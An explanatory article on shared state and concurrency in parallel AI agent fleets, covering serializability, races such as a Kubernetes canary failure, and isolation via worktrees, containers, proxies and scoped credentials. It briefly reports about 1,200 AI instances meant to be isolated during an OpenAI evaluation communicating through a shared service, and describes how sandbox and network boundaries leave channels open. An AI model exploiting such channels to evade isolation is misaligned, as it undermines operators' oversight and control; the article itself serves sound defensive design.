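# Shared state, memory and side effects in parallel AI agent deployments

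## What parallel agent instances share

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model specifies, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. An operator can run many copies of the same agent at once. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own text to work from and its own sequence of actions, and the instances that run at the same time for one operator make up a *fleet*. Instances in a fleet usually open the same files, update the same customer records, read the same stored notes and send requests to the same outside companies. Designers of databases and distributed systems have dealt with this kind of sharing since the 1970s, and much of their vocabulary applies to agents, though some of their assumptions do not.

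Some fleets are already large. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to a Reuters report by Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform as the company's most-used, so the total across all of Anthropic's platforms is presumably higher. Both articles also report that Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of those came from the same platform, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. These figures are Anthropic's own. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its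 employees worked.

The number of agents on a single job is smaller than a company-wide total, but it is a better guide to how often instances meet, since two agents on unrelated projects may never touch the same record. Kimi Agent Swarm, a product of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job, according to *CoAgent*, a paper on controlling concurrent agents (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

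### How an instance works

The software around the model is called the *harness*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the infrastructure that turns a "stateless text-completion engine" into an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps. *Stateless* means that the model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness or another system has to store whatever the agent retains between steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, divides the harness into six parts, including a context manager that selects the text the model receives, an action interface that carries out the actions the model requests, and a store for state and finished work.

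*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools with the input each one accepts, a note on permissions, the current folder, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this shell command with these arguments". The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final answer.

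An instance's *context* is the text the model works from at any moment: instructions, messages, tool results and the model's own earlier output. New text is almost always added to the end, and each new Codex prompt begins with the previous one, word for word. If the permissions change partway through, the harness adds a message about the change and leaves the old message in place. It does this to reduce cost, because providers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of a prompt has not changed. The exception is *compaction*, in which Codex replaces a context that has grown too long for the model with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

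Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only requests an operation, which either the operator's code or Anthropic's servers then perform. For web search and code execution on Anthropic's servers, several rounds can pass before the operator's software receives any response. A single model response can also contain more than one tool call, so even one instance may have several operations under way. Some calls only fetch information, while others have a *side effect*, a change outside the instance's context, such as an email sent or a record updated.

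### Shared weights, separate conversations

Two instances of one model use the same weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. They therefore have the same general knowledge and similar habits, and they tend to respond in similar ways to identical text. Processing a request does not change the weights, so nothing one instance reads while working reaches the other through them.

Parallel instances also do not share a conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, its main programming interface is stateless, so software must send the full conversation with every request. Codex works the same way. OpenAI's interface does let software refer to an earlier response by an identifier instead of resending everything, but the software must still supply that identifier. Reusing computation for requests with identical openings does not create a channel between instances either, because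 a new request must already contain the matching text.

An instance can learn what another has found only if software copies text from one context into the other, or if one instance writes somewhere the other reads. In this respect, instances are more like programs on separate machines than threads in one program, which can all read the same variables directly.

### Five places where state can live

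For example, a customer of an online shop might receive a broken lamp, complain in the shop's chat window, email photographs, and dispute the charge through a billing form. Three instances of the shop's support agent, here called the chat, email and billing instances, each pick up one of the messages. What they know and what they can change is spread across five places, which differ in who can read, change and restore their contents.

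| Place | In the support fleet | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can restore an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The chat transcript, with the order details the chat instance looked up | That instance's model; the operator, through the harness | The harness, which appends to it and sometimes condenses it | The operator, if the harness kept the earlier text |
| Workspace | A folder with the photographs and a half-written damage claim | Every instance whose tools run there | The same instances, within their permissions | The operator, if it keeps snapshots or a version history |
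| Persistent memory | A stored note that the customer prefers email | Every instance that the harness connects to the store | Instances with write access; the operator | The operator, if the store keeps old versions |
| Systems the operator controls | The order database and the ticket queue | Instances, employees and other programs with access | The same parties, within their permissions | The operator, from a backup or by writing the old value back |
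| Systems others control | The card processor, the courier's bookings, the customer's inbox | Anyone the owner admits, as far as the owner allows | The owner; instances only through requests the owner accepts | The owner, where restoration is possible at all |

Only the context is private to one instance. Everything below it in the table becomes *shared state* as soon as a second instance can read or change it. The context is also the easiest to restore. Every request carries the whole history, so a harness can cut the history back to its fortieth item and resend it, giving the model exactly the text it had at that point. This does not undo any changes to the order database.

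A workspace consists of the files and running processes on the machine where an instance's tools operate. Permissions there depend on both the instance and the tool. Codex places a *sandbox*, an enforced limit on file and network access, around its own shell tool. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own restrictions. An operator who wants to know which instances can alter a folder therefore has to check every tool each instance has.

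Persistent memory consists of records that outlast a session and reappear in later contexts. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts one memory pool shared by all agents with a separate store for each, and places most real systems somewhere between. It also finds that standard access rules remain underspecified, including whether one agent may read another's long-term memory. In the shop's case, somebody has to decide whether the note about email belongs to the customer's file or to the instance that wrote it.

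The fleet is usually one of several writers to the systems that the operator controls. A warehouse employee can change the lamp order by hand while all three instances have it open. Because the operator has full authority over such a system, it can restore the system from a backup, but restoring a backup from noon also discards whatever the employee entered at half past twelve.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, sorts state by role rather than location. It describes three layers: what the agent carries forward, such as facts and open tasks; the permissions, credentials and records of origin that determine how the agent may use it; and external commitments, such as payments and sent messages, which the agent "does not fully own once committed". This division shows, as the table does not, that a credential such as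 an access key for the card processor is itself state and can link places. The processor issues the key, the operator stores it, and all three instances may use it. Unless the operator arranges otherwise, the processor's records then show only the shop's account, not which instance made a request.

### Reads and writes

Lyu and colleagues sort tool calls by how they affect state outside the context. A *read* returns a value without changing that state. When the chat instance looks up the lamp order and receives "delivered", that word stays in its context even if the order later changes, which would leave the instance with a *stale view*. The harness can update the view only by reading again or by adding a message about the change.

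A *blind write* sets a value without regard to what was there before, such as marking the ticket "urgent" or deleting a draft. A *read-modify-write* builds on the existing state, such as adding a line to the ticket's history or creating a new return label under the next free number. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking the ticket "urgent" is idempotent, but creating a return label is not, because doing it twice leaves two labels. Blind writes correspond roughly to the web's PUT and DELETE commands, which set or remove a named item, and read-modify-writes to the POST command, which typically creates a new one. An update that merges one field into a record may build on the old record and still be idempotent, but Lyu and colleagues class such updates as read-modify-writes to be safe.

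The form of a call does not show where its value came from. Suppose the billing instance reads a store-credit balance of €20, adds €30 in its context, and sends the command "set balance to €50". The command passes the repetition test, since sending it twice still leaves €50, but the €50 depends on the earlier reading of €20. A database engineer would call this sequence a read-modify-write. Here the "modify" step happens in the model's context, so the database has no record of it. If the instance had sent "add €30" instead, the database would have done the addition.

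### Transactions and the ACID properties

Many tasks need several reads and writes that make sense only together. If the shop gives the customer €30 in credit for the lamp, it has to add the credit to her balance and mark the ticket as settled. A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes meant to take effect together or not at all, and the *commit* is the point at which its effects become final. Until the commit, the database can abandon the transaction and discard its changes.

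A database transaction should guarantee four properties, abbreviated ACID. *Atomicity* means that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. If the server crashes after raising the balance but before updating the ticket, the database cancels the increase. *Consistency* means that a transaction leaves the data in agreement with the database's rules. The database can refuse a credit larger than the price of the order if somebody has entered that rule, but it can't enforce a rule that appears only in the instances' instructions. *Durability* means that committed changes survive a crash or a power cut.

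Once instances run in parallel, the property that matters most is *isolation*, the degree to which one party's unfinished work is kept from affecting another. With isolation, the chat instance cannot look up the customer halfway through the transaction and find the new balance beside an unsettled ticket. Databases offer several levels of isolation. At the strictest level, execution is *serializable*, meaning that the outcome is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues apply this standard to whole agents, with two requirements. Every read must return what the agent would have read at its place in the order, and every object must end in the state that order would have produced. If three support instances met the standard, the customer's affairs would end up as though one employee had handled her chat, her email and her billing form in turn.

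An agent's task usually runs as a series of small transactions, even if a person thinks of it as one piece of work, because a tool's write to a live system normally takes effect as soon as it executes. Each of the billing instance's writes therefore commits separately, with pauses in between while the model processes its context. Lyu and colleagues put the length of an agent's transaction at seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for a typical database transaction. The task's state is also spread across separate systems. If the billing instance refunds the card and then closes the ticket, the refund becomes final in the processor's system and the closure in the shop's database. The shop's database can guarantee all four properties for the ticket but none of them for the refund.

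## Stale views and conflicting writes

Two instances can each follow their instructions correctly and still leave shared records in a state that neither would have produced alone. Database researchers call such outcomes *anomalies*. They usually arise when one instance reads a value and another changes it before the first has finished processing it and written a result that depends on it.

### Lost updates, stale reads and write skew

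In a *lost update*, two instances read the same value, each computes a new value from it, and the later write erases the earlier one. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp has €20 of store credit. The billing instance reads €20 and adds €30 for the lamp, while the email instance reads €20 and adds €10 for late delivery. The billing instance writes €50, and then the email instance writes €30, leaving the customer with €30 instead of €60. The database raised no error because both commands were valid. Both credits would have been kept if each instance had sent a command to add its amount to the balance instead of writing a new total.

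Files have the same problem, because an instance may write back a whole file after editing a few lines. *Position*, a paper by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two coding agents that each change a different function in the same file. Whichever agent saves last overwrites the other's change with its old copy of that function.

A *stale read* causes trouble when an instance acts on a value that has changed since the instance read it. In the paper's main example, one agent finds a function named f_A in utils.py and starts writing a file, main.py, that uses it. Meanwhile, another agent renames the function func_A. The first agent finishes main.py with the old name, and the program fails because main.py imports a name that no longer exists.

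In *write skew*, two instances read overlapping data and each changes a different part of it, and together the changes break a rule that either change alone would have respected. Suppose the shop allows a refund or a replacement for a broken item, but not both. The chat instance checks that nobody has refunded the lamp and books a replacement. The billing instance checks that nobody has booked a replacement and issues a refund. If both checks happen before either action, the customer gets a refund and a replacement. Each instance wrote to its own record, so a search for overwritten data would miss the conflict.

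### Serializability and the dependency graph

A parallel run is serializable if its result matches that of running the agents one at a time in at least one order. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one agent sets x to half of y and another sets y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8, running the agents in sequence gives either x = 4 and y = 2, or x = 2 and y = 4. If both agents read before either writes, the result is x = 4 and y = 4, which neither order can produce.

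Ten instances have 3,628,800 possible orders, so comparing a run with all of them is impractical. Database theory offers a shortcut, the *precedence graph*. It has one point for each transaction (here, each instance's whole task) and an arrow wherever the run shows that one instance must come before another. An arrow runs from A to B in three cases:

- A writes a value and B then reads it.
- A writes an object and B then writes the same object.
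- A reads an object and B then overwrites it. A must come first because it saw the version from before B's change. This is an *antidependency*.

If the arrows never lead back to their starting point, any order that follows them is a valid serial order. A cycle means some instance would have to come both before and after another. In the store-credit example, the billing instance read the balance before the email instance changed it, and the email instance read it before the billing instance changed it. These two antidependencies point in opposite directions, so they form a cycle. The refund and the replacement form the same kind of cycle across two records.

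In the import example, by contrast, the agent writing main.py read utils.py before the other agent changed it, which gives one arrow and no cycle. If the renaming agent never looks for code that uses the function, writing main.py first and renaming afterwards produces the same broken import. If the renaming agent does search the project for uses, but searches before main.py exists, that adds an arrow in the other direction and the run is no longer serializable. Had main.py been written first, the search would have found it and the agent could have updated it. So whether this is a concurrency failure depends on what the renaming agent read. Lyu and colleagues make the same distinction. They assume that every serial order of the tasks gives each agent a workable starting point, and they classify failures outside that assumption as specification failures.

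The graph test can also reject a harmless run. Suppose the chat instance reads a ticket's priority, the email instance sets it to "high", the chat instance sets it to "low", and the billing instance sets it to "urgent". The arrows between the chat and email instances form a cycle, but running the chat, email and billing instances one after another, in that order, would give the same reading and the same final priority. So a run can be serializable even when its graph has a cycle, although an acyclic graph does guarantee serializability. With only two instances, it is easy to write out both orders and compare the results.

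### The Kubernetes canary

Lyu and colleagues recorded a non-serializable run on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes runs each program from a packaged copy called a *container image*, and a *deployment* specifies which image to run and how many copies. A faulty update had put three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) on the wrong image. One instance, the repair instance, had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Its task came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark of faults in cloud systems.

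The other instance had to prepare a *canary release* of geo, meaning a separate deployment that would later receive a small share of live traffic. It had to read which image geo was using and create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image and no running copies. This is what happened, with times in seconds:

| Time | Event | What the repair instance's context contains | What the canary instance's context contains |
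|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update has put geo, profile and reservation on the wrong image | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Before 4.5 | The repair instance lists the deployments | Three deployments to fix | Nothing yet |
| 4.5 | The canary instance reads geo's image | Three deployments to fix | Geo's image, which is the wrong one |
| 6.1 | The canary instance creates geo-canary with that image | Three deployments to fix; geo-canary is missing | The same image for geo and geo-canary |
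| 8.2 | The repair instance corrects its three deployments | Three deployments fixed | Geo's old image, now stale |

Both instances then reported success. If the repair instance had run first, geo would have been on the correct image when the canary instance copied it. If the canary instance had run first, the repair instance would have found four deployments on the wrong image and fixed them all. Either order would have left geo-canary on the correct image, but the parallel run left it on the wrong one. Because geo-canary had no running copies, no alarm would have gone off until the release sent customers' traffic to it.

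The graph has a cycle here too. The canary instance read geo's image before the repair instance changed it, so the canary instance must come first. But the repair instance listed the deployments before geo-canary existed, so it must also come first. Listing deployments counts as reading every deployment that could have appeared on the list, including those not yet created. In database terminology, a record that appears after a search it would have matched is a *phantom*.

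The paper's timings are inconsistent. The trace puts the repair at 8.2 seconds, but a later case study puts that write at 15.7 seconds, even though it describes the first 15 seconds of its run as identical to this one. Both accounts give the same order of events, and the anomaly depends only on that order.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that "no stronger model would act differently", because every read was accurate and every write was justified when it happened. This conclusion seems too strong. Before finishing, the repair instance listed the deployments again, saw geo-canary, and classed it as outside the incident. In the canary-first order, Lyu and colleagues expect the same instance to treat geo-canary as a fourth deployment to repair. A more careful model could not have avoided the stale list, but it might have caught the damage by checking geo-canary's image at the end.

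### Why separate write sets are not enough

A common precaution is to prevent any two instances from changing the same thing. According to Lyu and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts the members of an agent team to work on separate sets of files. The canary run already followed this rule. The repair instance changed geo, profile and reservation, and the canary instance changed only geo-canary.

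Separating the writes removes arrows between two writes to the same object, and it would have prevented the lost store credit. It doesn't remove antidependencies, though, and both arrows in the canary cycle are antidependencies. The rule that the canary should match geo also involves both instances' work, so neither instance could enforce it by managing only its own objects.

An operator could go further and keep each instance from reading what another is changing. The restriction would have to apply in both directions. If one instance reads geo before the repair and profile after it, that instance has to come both before and after the repair instance, even if the repair instance reads nothing the first one changes. Complete separation is hard to arrange because agents search whole code repositories, list everything in a cluster and form their plans as they work, so an operator often can't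 say in advance what they will read. Separate copies of the files hide other instances' unfinished edits, but each copy can still go out of date.

### The argument that coordination failures are concurrency failures

Yang and colleagues make the much broader claim that many failures researchers attribute to poor communication or coordination between agents are really concurrency failures. They conclude that designers should build conflict detection and isolation into multi-agent systems from the start.

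Yang and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose agents read or change shared state during long periods of model processing, and they accept that agents with separate inputs face less risk. But they define shared state broadly enough to include an agent's mailbox, since other agents can write to it. The claim therefore covers nearly any team of agents that exchanges messages.

The next premise is sound. Model processing makes an agent's transaction much longer than a database's, so other agents have far more time to change a value before the agent acts on it. If other instances rewrite a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that the file changes within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/600). That is about 0.0008% for a five-millisecond database transaction and about 9.5% for an agent that takes a minute between its read and its write. The exact figures depend on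 the assumed rate.

Yang and colleagues then sort failures into four kinds of hazard, but this step is weaker. Besides the lost update and the stale read, they describe a *stale correction*, in which one agent sends out a plan, another sends a correction, and a third begins the original plan before the correction reaches it. They treat this as a failure of isolation, which they define as equivalence to some serial execution. But the executor would also have carried out the uncorrected plan if the planner, the executor and the corrector had run one at a time in that order, so their definition does not rule this out. *Strict serializability* also requires the serial order to respect clock time. It would rule out the case where the correction was complete before the executor began, but not the case where the executor had already started.

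The paper's remaining hazard comes from games such as Minecraft, where an agent acts on a message about a state of the world that another agent has since changed. Here too, the same result can occur when the agents act one after another. Telling agents about changes sooner would help with both failures, but unlike the lost update, neither shows a lack of isolation as the paper defines it.

Yang and colleagues also argue that better models will not resolve conflicts by themselves, because a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, regardless of model quality. Arithmetic partly supports this. If each pair of instances has an independent 1% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict among ten instances (45 pairs) is 1 − 0.99^45, or about 36%. Among thirty instances (435 pairs), it is almost 99%. But the 1% depends on how the operator divides the work, and a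 hundred instances on unrelated projects may never conflict. Many conflicts are also harmless, such as when one instance adds a line to a log that another has read but does not rely on.

Shared records can eventually agree even though the actions they record broke a rule. If one instance refunds a customer and another sends a replacement, every copy of the shop's records could agree that the customer received both, when the shop's rule allows only one.

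### What the failure figures measure

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that parallel agents can fail this way. To support the claim that *many* failures have this cause, Yang and colleagues rely on two figures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MAST classification of failures. The first is a failure rate of 41% to 86.7% for multi-agent systems. The second is the 36.9% of failures classed as "inter-agent misalignment", which Yang and colleagues attribute to stale reads and inconsistent state.

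Cemri and colleagues studied seven multi-agent frameworks. Annotators read records of their runs, called *traces*, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Agreement among three annotators was weak at first, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but rose to 0.88 after they refined the definitions. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but they only classify what went wrong in a run and don't show whether two agents' actions overlapped in time.

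The two figures also measure different things. The range of 41% to 86.7% is the share of tasks that systems failed for any reason. The low end comes from the AG2 framework on mathematics problems, and the high end comes from AppWorld, where agents operate services such as email and music. Cemri and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly, because the benchmarks differ. Misalignment accounts for 36.9% of the failures that annotators labelled, not 36.9% of runs. That figure comes from an early version of the study with just over 200 traces. In the latest version, with 1,642 traces, the share is about 32%.

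MAST's misalignment category has six parts: conversation resets, failure to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. The last is the most common, at 13.2% of all labelled failures in the latest version, but an agent can make that error without a second agent. An agent that ignores another's input might be working from a stale view, but it might also have received the message and disregarded it. None of the six covers two agents changing the same object at once. Lyu and colleagues nonetheless cite MAST for failures that include "agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other".

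The study by Cemri and colleagues contains little evidence of agents running at the same time. Of the seven frameworks, they describe only HyperAgent as working in parallel, and it supplied 30 of the 1,642 traces, or less than 2%. They do not state an execution order for two others, Magentic-One and OpenManus. MetaGPT works as an assembly line, and ChatDev moves through phases of design, coding and testing. When one agent finishes before the next begins, a misunderstanding between them is not evidence of a race, which is a failure that depends on the timing of overlapping work.

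Stale views can still occur when agents take turns. An agent could read a file in one turn, wait while another agent edits it, and rely on the old text in its next turn. Software that runs agents in sequence can prevent this by passing on an updated context, or by clearing the context so that the agent has to read the file again. Some MAST failures may have arisen this way, but the published categories do not separate them, so the 36.9% cannot be used to estimate concurrency failures. MAST also does not show that such failures are rare, since it hardly sampled the systems where they would occur.

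Other researchers interpret the same category differently. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models track what other agents know, treats misalignment as a failure to follow other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. It adds that agents often fail to combine information even after exchanging it successfully, a problem that fresher data would not fix. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents in the systems behind MAST shared a workspace and an orchestrator, a component that directs them. Some of MAST's failures, including conversation resets, require a shared process, so they do not arise among parallel instances, which each have their own context.

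Cemri and colleagues' experiments also suggest other causes. They changed how systems specified agents' roles and arranged their work, and they report a 15.6% improvement for ChatDev that did not depend on locks or conflict detection. Many failures remained after these changes.

The rest of the evidence that Yang and colleagues cite is mixed. On Silo-Bench, a test of coordination between agents, they report that 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting answers too early. They blame the lack of a *barrier*, a point where every agent must wait for the others, but an agent might also submit early because it misjudges how much it knows. They also cite a system called MegaAgent, which finished in 800 seconds instead of 4,505 when its groups ran in parallel, but that result doesn't measure errors. The results for CAID, a system for coding agents, are more relevant. It scored 63.3% with separate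 working copies and 55.5% with a shared workspace. Yang and colleagues leave more rigorous testing of their argument to future work.

The failure rates of 41% to 86.7% also come from older models, GPT-4o and the Claude 3 family. The latest version of MAST adds GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, which all date from 2023 to early 2025. Current models may fail far fewer of these tasks, particularly where the cause was a mismatch between reasoning and action. Races could persist, because the instances' reads in the canary run were accurate and the problem was their timing.

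Lyu and colleagues tested directly whether timing causes failures by running the same tasks with the same model, DeepSeek's low-cost v4-flash, in sequence and in parallel. They used ten pairs of tasks and ran each pair ten times, counting a parallel run as correct if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. Without any coordination, only 13% of parallel runs were correct. This is much better evidence that timing causes failures than the misalignment figure from MAST. But the tasks in the original benchmarks never competed for the same object, so Lyu and colleagues wrote the second task in each pair by hand to make the two collide. The 13% therefore applies to tasks that conflict in this way and doesn't measure how often tasks conflict in an ordinary fleet.

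## Isolating workspaces, networks and credentials

Operators give parallel instances separate copies of files, separate machines or separate accounts to keep them from overwriting each other's work. Each of these boundaries protects only some kinds of shared state, so an operator often needs several at once.

*ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of 14 practitioners who ran AI coding sessions in parallel, found that 11 split their code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's outputs. Two kept each session in a separate project. Another set no boundaries and resolved conflicts afterwards.

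### Worktrees and clones

Coding agents usually work on projects kept in Git, a program that records the history of a set of files. Git calls each saved version a *commit*, which is different from a database commit. A *branch* is a name for one line of commits. Before making a commit, a user adds the changes it should include to the *index*, or staging area. An ordinary working folder has one index, so instances working in the same folder share the index as well as the files.

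The essay *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* describes a commit its writer made while two other agents were working in the same folder. The writer had staged two files, but the commit also included 32 file deletions that the other agents had staged before finishing the related work. Minutes earlier, the writer had told another agent to check the index before every commit. The mistake did no damage because the contents of the deleted files already existed elsewhere.

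A *worktree* is an additional working folder attached to the same repository. According to Git's documentation, each worktree has its own index and its own HEAD, the marker that records which version the folder has open. Worktrees share nearly all branches and tags, which Git calls *references*, and, by default, the settings file. Git normally prevents one branch from being open in two worktrees, so two instances don't accidentally add to the same branch. An instance can still change a setting or delete a tag that all the others use.

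A full *clone* has its own references, settings and history, and it exchanges work with other clones only when somebody sends or fetches it. It takes more disk space and setup time than a worktree. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) chose worktrees for its system, Vesper, because cloning a large repository for every agent was impractical. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents keep tests up to date, preferred worktrees to a separate container for each project because they were lighter. It describes the Git history its worktrees share as read-only, but this does not fit instances that save their own work. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Git commands in a worktree write to the main repository's .git directory.

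Claude Code also tries to keep an instance inside its worktree. It blocks edits to files in the main folder, commands that run there, and Git commands that point there. It does not track which files a shell command writes, so a copy command can still overwrite a file in the main folder unless the operator's permissions or sandbox prevent it. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that creates a worktree for every task but works directly in the user's folder if that folder is not a Git repository or has no commits. This keeps the assistant running, but an error would be better for an operator who relies on the separation.

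A private copy can also be out of date from the start. By default, a new Claude Code worktree starts from the remote repository's main branch, but Claude Code fetches that branch only if the last fetch of any kind was more than 24 hours ago. If the fetch fails, it uses the version it already has. An instance can therefore start work on code that is most of a day old, or older.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) measured the effect of worktrees in CAID, the coding system whose scores Yang and colleagues cite. It compared a single agent, several agents sharing one folder and told to keep their work separate, and several agents that each had their own worktree.

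| Benchmark | One agent | Several agents, one folder | Several agents, separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

Commit0-Lite gives agents an explicit file structure, so a manager can assign files that do not overlap. PaperBench provides no such structure, and the team working on it in a shared folder did worse than a single agent. Instructions to work separately seem to help only if the agents can tell in advance how to divide the work.

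### What a private copy of the files leaves shared

The Prompt Shelf, a blog on coding tools, notes that sessions in separate worktrees on one machine still share environment variables, the local database and the network. Full clones on that machine have the same problem.

Suppose two instances are changing the shop's website, and both start a test server on *port* 3000. A port is a numbered address at which one program on a machine accepts connections, so the second server fails to start. If the second instance overlooks the error and runs its tests, they connect to the first instance's server and check the wrong code. If the instances also share a database, one instance's test might empty the table of orders just before the other's test counts them, and the second instance would then look for a fault in code that works.

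In one of its own projects, OpenAI made the application start separately for each worktree, so that Codex could run one copy per change. Each worktree also got its own copy of the tools that collect the application's logs and measurements.

A *container* gives an instance its own view of the machine, including its own files, running processes and usually ports. Containers on a Linux machine all use the same operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A *virtual machine* runs its own kernel, so it isolates the instance more strongly, but it is slower to start and takes more resources to copy. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment recommends containers or virtual machines for operators who need more than restrictions on individual programs.

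Neither worktrees nor containers separate anything outside the machine. If ten containers hold the address and password of one test database, the agent instances in them share that database, just as instances in ten worktrees would. The table lists the usual boundaries and what each leaves shared unless the operator separates it too.

| Boundary | What each instance has to itself | What stays shared |
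|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Files, index, open branch | Git references and settings, ports, caches, test databases, credentials, rate limits |
| Full clone | Files, index, Git references and settings | The repository that the clones send work to, ports, caches, test databases, credentials, rate limits |
| Container | Files, processes, usually ports | The machine's kernel, folders and caches connected from outside, remote databases, credentials passed in, rate limits |
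| Virtual machine | Files, processes, ports, kernel | The physical machine, connected folders, remote databases, credentials passed in, rate limits |
| Database branch | Rows and table structure | Files, program memory, caches outside the database, outside services |
| Network restriction | A list of addresses the instance may reach | Every service on that list, with whatever other instances have stored there |
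| Separate account at a service | Records, permissions, often the rate limit | The service's own systems, and any person or record that both accounts can reach |

A *rate limit* is the number of requests a service accepts in a given period. Services often count requests by account, so an instance that repeats a failing request in a loop can use up the allowance for the whole fleet, even if each instance runs on a separate machine.

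### Network restrictions

Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code sends all internet traffic through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests. The proxy restricts which domains a process can connect to and prompts the user about new ones. The sandbox's file limits protect this restriction, since an instance that could change files outside its folder might alter the network settings.

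The proxy checks where a request is going but, according to Anthropic's documentation, does not otherwise inspect the traffic by default. If two instances are allowed to reach the same code-hosting site, one can leave a file there for the other to read. The same applies to a package registry that accepts uploads, a shared document or a ticket queue. In July 2026, about 1,200 instances that OpenAI had meant to isolate during an evaluation communicated through a shared service, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

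To find the paths by which one instance can affect another, an operator has to list every service both can reach and check whether either can write to it. Removing write access closes the direct path, though an instance might still affect another indirectly, for example by using up a shared rate limit. A proxy can also apply rules to the content of requests, but it has to decrypt them first.

### An identity for each instance

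An instance's tools and credentials determine what it can change, so they are part of its isolation. If the chat instance has no refund tool and no credential that the card processor would accept, it cannot issue refunds, whatever its context contains. An instruction not to issue refunds is weaker because it depends on the model following it.

Suppose the shop's three support instances share one access key for the card processor, and a customer receives two refunds for the same lamp within a minute. The processor's records show only the shop's account, so to find out which instance sent each refund, the operator has to compare the refund times with each harness's record of tool calls. The operator still may not be able to tell if both the billing and email instances were active, or if a script that one of them had started sent the request later. Revoking the key to stop the instance at fault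 would also cut off the other two.

An operator can avoid both problems by giving each instance its own identity, such as "billing-17", and issuing that identity a *token*, a credential that usually covers only certain operations and often expires. Billing-17's token might allow refunds of up to €50 on one order for the next fifteen minutes. The service would reject a request to refund any other order, whether it resulted from a misreading, outdated data or a malicious instruction in a customer's email. A stolen copy of the token would stop working within fifteen minutes.

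If tokens expire quickly, the harness has to renew them during tasks that run for hours, and it should check that the task is still active before each renewal. A new session that takes over the work should have a new identity, or the record will again combine the actions of two instances. Separate tokens for one account may still share a rate limit.

Many services issue only broad credentials. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a way around this for code stored on GitHub. The Git program inside the sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the instance is sending work only to its assigned branch, then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. The instance never holds the real token, so it cannot use it for anything else or pass it on. However, the requests may all reach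 GitHub under the same account, in which case only the proxy's records can show which instance sent each one.

Convenience features can undo this separation. Developers often keep secret keys in a .env file that Git doesn't track, so a new worktree lacks it. Anthropic's Claude Code has a setting that copies such files into every worktree it creates, which gives all the instances the same keys. If a user permanently allows a command in one worktree, Claude Code normally applies that permission to every worktree of the repository, even after the original worktree is removed. An approval that made sense for one task therefore also covers instances working on tasks the user wasn't considering.

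Narrow credentials limit which instances may act on a resource, but not when they act. If two instances hold separate, correctly limited tokens for the same store-credit balance, one can still overwrite the other's update.

### The C compiler experiment

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a long test of separate workspaces. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The instances wrote it in Rust, without internet access, and the goal was for it to compile Linux. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, but it used GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86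 machines.

Each instance worked in its own container, on its own clone of a central repository. When it finished a task, it fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, and pushed the result back. The harness then started a new session in a fresh container. No instance directed the others, and they could communicate only through the repository.

An instance claimed a task, such as parsing "if" statements, by writing a small text file to a folder named current_tasks. Two instances could each create the same file in their own clones, but the central repository accepts new work only if it is based on the latest version. The slower instance therefore had to fetch that version, found the task already claimed, and picked another.

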